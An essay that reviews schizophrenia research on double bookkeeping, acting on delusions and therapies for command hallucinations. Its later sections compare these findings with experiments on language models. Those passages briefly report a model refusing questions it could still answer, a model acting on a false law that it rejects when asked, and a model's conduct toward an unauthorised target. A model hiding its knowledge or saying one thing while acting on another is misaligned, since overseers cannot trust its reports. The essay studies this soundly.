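*Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder* (Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas, 2023) is, by its own account, the first empirical study of the phenomenon. The researchers interviewed 25 patients in and around Copenhagen, 24 with schizophrenia and one with a related, milder disorder. Each interview lasted one to four hours and covered the experience of two realities, how it began, how true the second reality seemed, and whether the patient considered it an illness. The researchers transcribed the recordings and agreed on the main themes.

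The study found that 24 of its 25 patients lived in two realities, and could not establish whether the other patient did. For 18 of the 24, the second reality gave access to something deeper or truer, such as a parallel world. The other six described a closed inner world in which they spent much of their time. Most patients traced the sense of two realities to childhood or early adolescence, and it usually persisted through remission. None of the 25 regarded their schizophrenia as an illness in the ordinary sense, though many called their anxiety or depression an illness.

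Patients felt best when they could keep the two realities apart, and in those periods they usually did not act on their psychotic experiences. The researchers relied on patients' own accounts for this and did not measure behaviour. They also excluded patients who were acutely ill, had a forensic status (usually because of an offence) or had experienced coercive treatment, so patients who had acted dangerously on their delusions were less likely to take part. The interviewers had already proposed their theory of double bookkeeping and had to ask every patient about two realities, so a more neutral interview might have produced a lower figure than 24 out of 25.

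### Two reasons for not acting

A patient may refrain from acting on a voice or idea because they recognise it as false. Another may still believe it but keep the belief separate from daily life. Only the first has insight without remission. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, as three patients in the 2023 study show.

| The experience | What the patient accepts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
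| Her frontal lobes are made of starlight | This makes no sense | A deep feeling that it is so |
| He is Jesus | The idea is a delusion and part of his illness | The belief that other people still think he is Jesus |
| Visions and voices | Other people cannot see or hear them | The sense of living in two parallel worlds |

The woman with the starlight idea comes closest to insight without remission, since she judged the idea false while still feeling that it was true. The man had relabelled his main delusion but still held a belief that followed from it. The patient with visions and voices could "easily keep them apart" from shared reality, but a patient can know that an experience is private without thinking it false. A clinician who asked only whether other people could hear the voices might mistake that knowledge for insight. According to Nilsson and colleagues, a patient may agree that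 a hallucination is unreal and accept medication for it, yet remain sure that it comes from another dimension.

Stephensen and colleagues reject the question of whether patients think their experiences are real, comparing it to asking someone with toothache whether the pain is real. The comparison works for hearing a voice, because a person cannot be wrong about having that experience. It works less well for the claim that armed agents are outside, because anyone could check that by looking.

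A patient's reason for not acting on a false idea affects when their self-restraint is likely to fail. A patient who keeps a conviction separate from their behaviour is still convinced, and may act on it if an acute episode breaks down that separation. A patient who recognises the idea as false has a reason not to act even when it becomes vivid, although that recognition can also weaken. A clinician cannot tell which kind of patient they are treating from calm behaviour alone.

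The same ambiguity could arise in a model that asserted a false claim when asked but never used it in its work. It would seem to have registered that the claim was false if only its actions were counted. The model with the false law of gravity acted on a claim that it could reject when questioned, which is the reverse of what the patient who bought the ice cream did.

### Whether delusions are beliefs

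Some philosophers conclude from cases like the ice cream that delusions are not beliefs at all. Bortolotti and Miyazono set out the argument as follows:

1. Beliefs, by their nature, guide action.
2. Delusions do not guide action.
3. Therefore, delusions are not beliefs.

The philosophers who accept this have proposed that delusions are acts of imagination, or states somewhere between believing and not believing.

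The second premise is not generally true. People have moved to other cities, left their jobs and cut off their families because of delusions. In *Acting on Delusions. I*, Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues interviewed 83 deluded patients soon after they entered hospital. Half reported acting on a delusion at least once in the previous month, though violence was uncommon. *Acting on delusions in patients suffering from schizophrenia* found that 51 of 77 patients (66%) had done so, and *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia* reports a similar figure, 61%.

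These rates seem to contradict Parnas and colleagues, who write that patients usually never act on the delusions most typical of schizophrenia. Timing explains part of the difference. Wessely and colleagues interviewed patients about ten days after admission on average, so most of the month they asked about fell before admission, when many patients would have been acutely ill, whereas double bookkeeping is clearest in stable patients. A patient who acted on a delusion once in that month could also have ignored it on most days. The rates combine patients who doubted their delusions with patients who were certain of them, so they do not show how much recognising a delusion as false reduces the chance of acting on it.

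Whether patients act on a delusion also depends on what counts as acting. Parnas and colleagues contrast two people who believed that their tap water was toxic. A woman with delusional disorder, an illness whose delusions usually concern things that could happen in everyday life, complained to her doctor and the authorities and came to suspect a conspiracy. A man with schizophrenia told no authority but stored his water in containers in "fresh air" before drinking it. His response was more private and stranger than hers, but he too was acting on the delusion. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* nevertheless finds that people with schizophrenia often neither seek proof of their delusions nor act on them.

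Bortolotti and Miyazono also question the first premise. Ordinary people often fail to act on what they believe, as everyday hypocrisy shows. A person may not act on a belief if they lack confidence, fear punishment or have no opportunity. Schizophrenia also reduces motivation, so a patient might intend to act on a delusion but never do so.

Low motivation could explain why a patient who believes he is a general gives no orders, but not why the man who bought the ice cream made the effort to walk out to where he said the killers were waiting. A person who believed this in the ordinary way and lacked motivation would have stayed inside. Cases like his are the best evidence that some delusions do not work like ordinary beliefs, but they are not evidence of this for the many delusions that people act on.

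The remaining disagreement is partly about how to use the word "belief". Some philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel, would reserve it for states that respond to evidence and guide action. Bortolotti and Miyazono prefer a broader use, because the stricter one would exclude many religious, superstitious and prejudiced beliefs. They also argue that calling a delusion a belief often helps other people understand and predict what the patient will do. In the case of the man and his ice cream, however, that description would have led to the wrong prediction.

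## Treatments that change how people act on a symptom that persists

Some patients act on their delusions, and drugs often fail to remove the symptoms. Several psychological therapies therefore try to change what patients do about a voice or belief that may never go away. The clearest tests of these therapies involve voices that give orders, because researchers can find out whether the patient obeyed.

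### Voices that give orders

*Clinical Correlates of Compliance, Appeasement and Resistance in Command Hallucinations* (Medas and Georgiades, 2026) reviews 56 studies of how people respond to hallucinated voices that give commands. Some people obey a command in full, some resist it, and others appease the voice by doing something milder. For example, one woman took a cold shower when voices ordered her to throw herself into the sea in winter.

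According to the review, 48% of people with command hallucinations obey in full, 31% obey partly or appease the voice, and 21% resist. These figures come from a single Australian study of 75 people, a third of them from forensic services, who looked back on one episode each. The figures don't measure the share of all commands that people obey, which could be much lower.

People tend to obey voices that they think mean well and resist voices that they think are hostile. People who saw a voice as all-powerful were more likely to obey it in nine of 11 studies, but they also resisted it more in all 13 studies of resistance. To explain this, Medas and Georgiades suggest that forensic patients tend to obey powerful voices and other patients tend to resist them. The findings may also conflict because most of the resistance studies used a questionnaire on how strongly people oppose a voice, and a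 person can oppose a voice and still obey it.

The review includes one small study of 31 people with command hallucinations, in which those who believed the voice was real were more likely to obey it. Recognising a voice as unreal may therefore help people hold back, but severe illness could also explain this by making a voice both more convincing and harder to resist.

### The COMMAND trial

*Cognitive behaviour therapy to prevent harmful compliance with command hallucinations (COMMAND)* (Birchwood, Michail and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of a therapy that targets the power people believe their voices have. The 197 participants, from four English cities, had heard harmful commands for at least six months, and had recently acted on them or were appeasing the voice. Most of the commands were about self-harm. In the nine months before the trial, 84% of participants had fully obeyed at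 least one severe command. Their average score on the resistance questionnaire was 21.4 out of 27, which means that many of them obeyed voices they strongly opposed.

All participants received their usual care, and half were also offered cognitive therapy, attending an average of 19 sessions over up to nine months. Therapist and patient examined four beliefs:

- that the voice has complete power and control
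- that the patient must obey or appease it or suffer severe punishment
- who the voice is, such as the Devil
- what the voice means, such as punishment for a past misdeed

They looked for evidence that the voice could predict the future or carry out its threats, and that the patient had no control over it.

Assessors who did not know which treatment a patient had received judged obedience from interviews, care records and, where possible, someone who knew the patient. If the accounts conflicted, they recorded the more serious behaviour.

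| | Therapy and usual care | Usual care only |
|---|---|---|
| Fully obeyed a severe command in months 1–9 | 41 of 85 (48%) | 49 of 89 (55%) |
| Fully obeyed a severe command in months 10–18 | 22 of 79 (28%) | 39 of 85 (46%) |
| Voice's perceived power (1–5): start → 9 → 18 months | 3.87 → 2.80 → 2.82 | 3.98 → 3.34 → 3.20 |
| Frequency of voices (0–4): start → 9 → 18 months | 2.98 → 2.49 → 2.39 | 2.91 → 2.42 → 2.23 |
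| Distress from voices (0–4): start → 9 → 18 months | 3.22 → 2.83 → 2.60 | 3.22 → 2.52 → 2.70 |

In the second period, 22 patients in the therapy group obeyed and 57 did not, compared with 39 and 46 in the other group. The odds of obeying were therefore 0.39 in the therapy group and 0.85 in the other, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.46, or 0.45 after statistical adjustment. The difference in the first nine months could easily have been due to chance. But the trial did not establish that the effect grew over time, so the fairest summary is the odds ratio for both periods together. It was 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.98, which only just excludes 1, the value for no effect. An earlier pilot trial with 38 people found a much larger difference.

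Voices became less frequent by about the same amount in both groups, probably because people had joined the trial when their problems were at their worst. Doses of antipsychotic drugs did not differ between the groups. In the trial's published plan, *A multi-centre, randomised controlled trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance*, Birchwood, Peters and colleagues (2011) had predicted that the therapy would reduce obedience to the voices without changing their frequency. They had also predicted less distress and depression, but the therapy had no significant effect on either.

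The trial may understate the benefit, because it counted a patient as obeying after a single act in nine months. Some patients who had harmed themselves weekly did so only once in that time and were still counted as obeying. But the comparison group received no extra therapy, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the work on beliefs from the effect of regular meetings with an attentive therapist.

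The trial also does not show that patients came to recognise their voices as false. A patient could believe that the Devil is speaking but cannot hurt them. The groups did not differ in ratings of delusions or in scores on questionnaires about whether the voice was all-powerful or all-knowing. The therapy did change how strong patients felt in relation to the voice, so it may have reduced obedience without producing insight.

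### How much perceived power explains

If the therapy works by weakening the voice's perceived power, its effect on obedience should shrink once an analysis accounts for the change in perceived power. Birchwood, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *The COMMAND trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance*, tested this using a seven-item power score from the end of treatment and obedience over the following nine months. They split the therapy's effect into a part that passes through perceived power and a part that does not. As odds ratios, the two parts multiply to give the total:

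0.763 (through power) × 0.526 (other routes) ≈ 0.40 (total)

The paper's summary describes the effect as "fully explained" by perceived power, but these estimates do not support that. On a logarithmic scale, where the two parts add up, perceived power accounts for

ln 0.763 / ln 0.402 = −0.27 / −0.91 ≈ 30%

of the effect. The confidence interval for the part through power was 0.46 to 0.94, so power probably played some role. The interval for the other routes was 0.22 to 1.50, which is compatible with a large effect or none, and the paper's discussion accepts that other routes may matter. When the researchers used only the single question about power, they could not show that it carried any of the effect.

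The trial randomised only the therapy, so it cannot establish whether a change in the voices' perceived power led patients to resist them. A patient who disobeys a voice and comes to no harm may conclude that it is weak, so a lower power score could partly be a result of resisting. The researchers adjusted for patients' condition at the start of the trial, including depression and childhood trauma, but this does not remove the effect of what happened during treatment.

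### Acceptance and commitment therapy

The COMMAND therapists challenged what patients believed about their voices, whereas acceptance and commitment therapy mostly leaves those beliefs alone and tries to reduce their influence on behaviour. Thomas, Shawyer and colleagues (2014) describe the therapy's two parts in *A randomised controlled trial of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) for psychosis*. In the acceptance part, patients practise observing a voice or thought without arguing with it, suppressing it or taking it literally. In the commitment part, they decide what matters to them, such as living independently, and act on that even if the symptom continues.

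Bach and Hayes (2002), in *The Use of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy to Prevent the Rehospitalization*, tested a short version of the therapy with 80 hospital patients who had hallucinations or delusions. Half received usual care, and the other half also had four sessions of 45 to 50 minutes. In one exercise, the patient went for a walk while the therapist followed behind, playing the patient's mind by commenting on everything they passed and recommending actions. The patient practised noticing the commentary while choosing what to do. In another, the patient imagined being attached to a lie detector and threatened with harm if it registered any anxiety, to illustrate how trying to control a feeling can make it worse.

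Over the next four months, 7 of 35 patients in the therapy group returned to hospital (20%), compared with 14 of 35 in the other group (40%). Comparing these proportions directly gives a p-value of about 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance. Bach and Hayes found a significant difference with a survival analysis, which also accounts for how long each patient stayed out of hospital.

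The therapy group reported more symptoms than the usual-care group but rated them as less believable on a scale from 0 to 100. Within the therapy group, patients who still reported symptoms were less likely to return to hospital than those who reported none. Bach and Hayes explain this by proposing that some patients deny their symptoms and that acceptance makes them more willing to admit them. The overall pattern of results held for every group except delusional patients who denied having symptoms.

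The evidence on believability is weaker than the evidence on readmission. Researchers asked patients for a believability rating only if they reported symptoms, and fewer patients in the usual-care group did, so the ratings come from two selected groups. Bach also delivered the therapy and conducted some of the follow-up interviews. The readmission figures came from hospital records, but only about one in five of the patients approached had agreed to take part.

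Later trials were less encouraging. Thomas and colleagues summarise a second trial, by Gaudiano and Herbert, in which 40 hospital patients received either enhanced usual care or about three hours of the therapy. In the therapy group, 28% were readmitted, compared with 45% in the usual care group. This difference was similar to the first trial's but not statistically significant. Bach, Gaudiano and colleagues (2013) combined the two trials in *Acceptance and commitment therapy for psychosis* and found that the therapy reduced readmissions and that lower believability appeared to account for the reduction. That analysis has the same problem as the one on perceived power, because nobody randomised believability.

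Neither trial was blinded or gave the comparison group an equivalent amount of attention. Shawyer, Farhall and colleagues (2012) corrected both problems in *A randomised controlled trial of acceptance-based cognitive behavioural therapy for command hallucinations*. They gave 43 people with command hallucinations either 15 sessions that combined acceptance with cognitive therapy, or befriending, in which a therapist offers friendly company. They found no strong evidence that the therapy was better, and no effect on obedience. But few participants were obeying harmful commands to begin with, and the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, so it remains unclear whether acceptance helps people disobey a voice.

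### Metacognitive training

Metacognitive training addresses general habits of reasoning. Lopez-Morinigo, Sánchez-Escribano Martínez and colleagues (2023) list its ten modules in *A pilot 1-year follow-up randomised controlled trial comparing metacognitive training to psychoeducation*. The modules cover how people explain events, jumping to conclusions, changing beliefs, empathy, memory, mood and self-esteem, and stigma. Trainers hope that learning about common errors will lead patients to doubt some of their own conclusions, and they do not ask patients to discuss their own delusions directly.

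*Baseline cognitive insight moderates the efficacy of metacognitive training for psychosis* (Goncalves, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier research. An overview of eight meta-analyses found that metacognitive training reduced delusions, hallucinations and other symptoms. The evidence on insight is weaker. In one meta-analysis of six trials, self-reflectiveness rose by 0.46 standard deviations (the usual spread of scores between patients), self-certainty fell by 0.23, and the composite score, self-reflectiveness minus self-certainty, rose by 1.11.

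These three figures do not fit together. With the spread of scores in Goncalves and colleagues' own data, the changes in the two parts should raise the composite by about

(0.46 × 5.0 + 0.23 × 3.5) / 6.4 ≈ 0.5

standard deviations. The higher figure may come from a different mix of trials, and it probably exaggerates the benefit.

Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues compared the training with psychoeducation, in which patients learn about their illness. They randomised 77 outpatients but analysed only the 34 who attended at least four sessions. After a year, average clinical insight scores had risen from 14.7 to 17.0 in the training group and from 16.9 to 17.5 in the psychoeducation group, with no significant difference between the groups. The training group had started lower, which left it more room to improve. Training seemed, at least at first, to reduce jumping to conclusions, a habit it teaches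 people to avoid. In the harder of two tests, the number of patients who jumped to conclusions fell from nine of 18 to two by the end of treatment, while in the psychoeducation group it stayed at five. At the one-year follow-up it was two in both groups.

Goncalves and colleagues combined individual data from 614 patients in 13 studies to find out who benefits from the training. Patients with the lowest composite scores for cognitive insight at the start improved by 0.58 standard deviations more than similar patients in control groups. For patients with moderate or high scores, the difference was only about 0.16 and could have been due to chance. Because 26.5% of patients already had high scores, earlier trials may have underestimated how much the training helps those with poor cognitive insight.

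The finding remained when the researchers allowed for differences between studies, but the extra benefit for patients with low starting scores was small. It explained only about 1% of the variation in later scores that treatment group and starting score left unexplained. The researchers accepted data from studies without their own control group, so the comparison was not purely between randomised patients. Cognitive insight is also self-reported, so patients who have learned that overconfidence is a mistake may describe themselves as less certain without making decisions any differently.

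Weakening a delusion is a different kind of success from COMMAND's, in which patients obeyed their voices less even though the voices continued. Neither the pilot trial nor the 2026 analysis measured whether patients acted on the delusions they still had.

### How far the comparison with models holds

COMMAND was informative because it measured the voices and the obedience separately. The therapy would have seemed useless if the researchers had measured only the voices, and with only obedience measured, they couldn't have ruled out that the voices had faded. Experiments on models need both measurements too. Che and colleagues' model, for example, had learned to refuse questions that it could still answer when forced, so its refusals alone would have suggested that it had lost the knowledge. McKenzie and colleagues came closer to COMMAND's design, since they kept steering a model off topic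 while they counted its recoveries.

A closer equivalent would start with the model that used a false law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it when asked to find an error. After an intervention, researchers would test whether the model still used the law and, separately, whether the law was still present, for instance by asking the model to continue a document that states it. If the model used the law less but could still produce it readily, the intervention would have changed how the model acted without removing the false content.

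Obedience rates in patients and models are not comparable, because people counted as obeying in COMMAND if they obeyed even one command in nine months, while most studies of models report failures per question. A person who heard one command a day and obeyed once would count, despite having obeyed only about 0.4% of the commands. Chen and colleagues' test of false premises is closer to COMMAND, because a premise counted as a failure if the model went along with it in any of up to ten tasks. In both, more opportunities to fail raise the figure.

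COMMAND's explanation of why people obey is harder to apply to models. Patients may obey because they fear what the voice will do to them, and many have lived with its threats for years. The experiments on models give no reason to think that a model fears a false claim or is distressed by it. A patient who disobeys and comes to no harm can remember this the next day, but a model in ordinary use learns nothing lasting from such an episode unless someone trains it on the episode or includes a record of it in a later prompt. Models do challenge a false statement less often when the user attributes it to a textbook, but trusting a usually reliable source is different from obeying a voice one believes is hostile.

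Therapy works through persuasion and practice, and the patient can argue, refuse or stop attending. Prompting a model can also offer reasons, and it leaves the weights unchanged, but its effect ends with the conversation. The effects of further training last longer, but training changes the weights directly instead of offering reasons. The success of four therapy sessions is therefore no reason to expect that telling a model to "just notice" a false claim would stop it from using the claim.

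Believability ratings are also hard to apply to AI models. Researchers who asked a model how strongly it believed a claim would get its stated confidence. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. A fall in stated belief might therefore accompany a change in action without explaining it.

The inferences that still hold are mostly about how to interpret results. A model that acts on a false claim less often has not necessarily lost the claim or recognised it as false, just as patients in the COMMAND trial may have disobeyed voices that they still thought were real. A model's behaviour can also change for reasons other than whether a claim is true. Claude Opus 4.7 engaged with its target much less after a notice that access was not permitted, but further evidence that the target was real made almost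 no difference.

Fewer reports of a problem do not necessarily mean improvement. In Bach and Hayes' trial, patients who admitted to symptoms after therapy did better than those who denied them. A developer who rewarded a model for never expressing doubt could likewise mistake its silence for improvement. Patients can also change how they act while a symptom persists, which is a good reason to look for the same in models. Only experiments on models can establish how often it happens in them.
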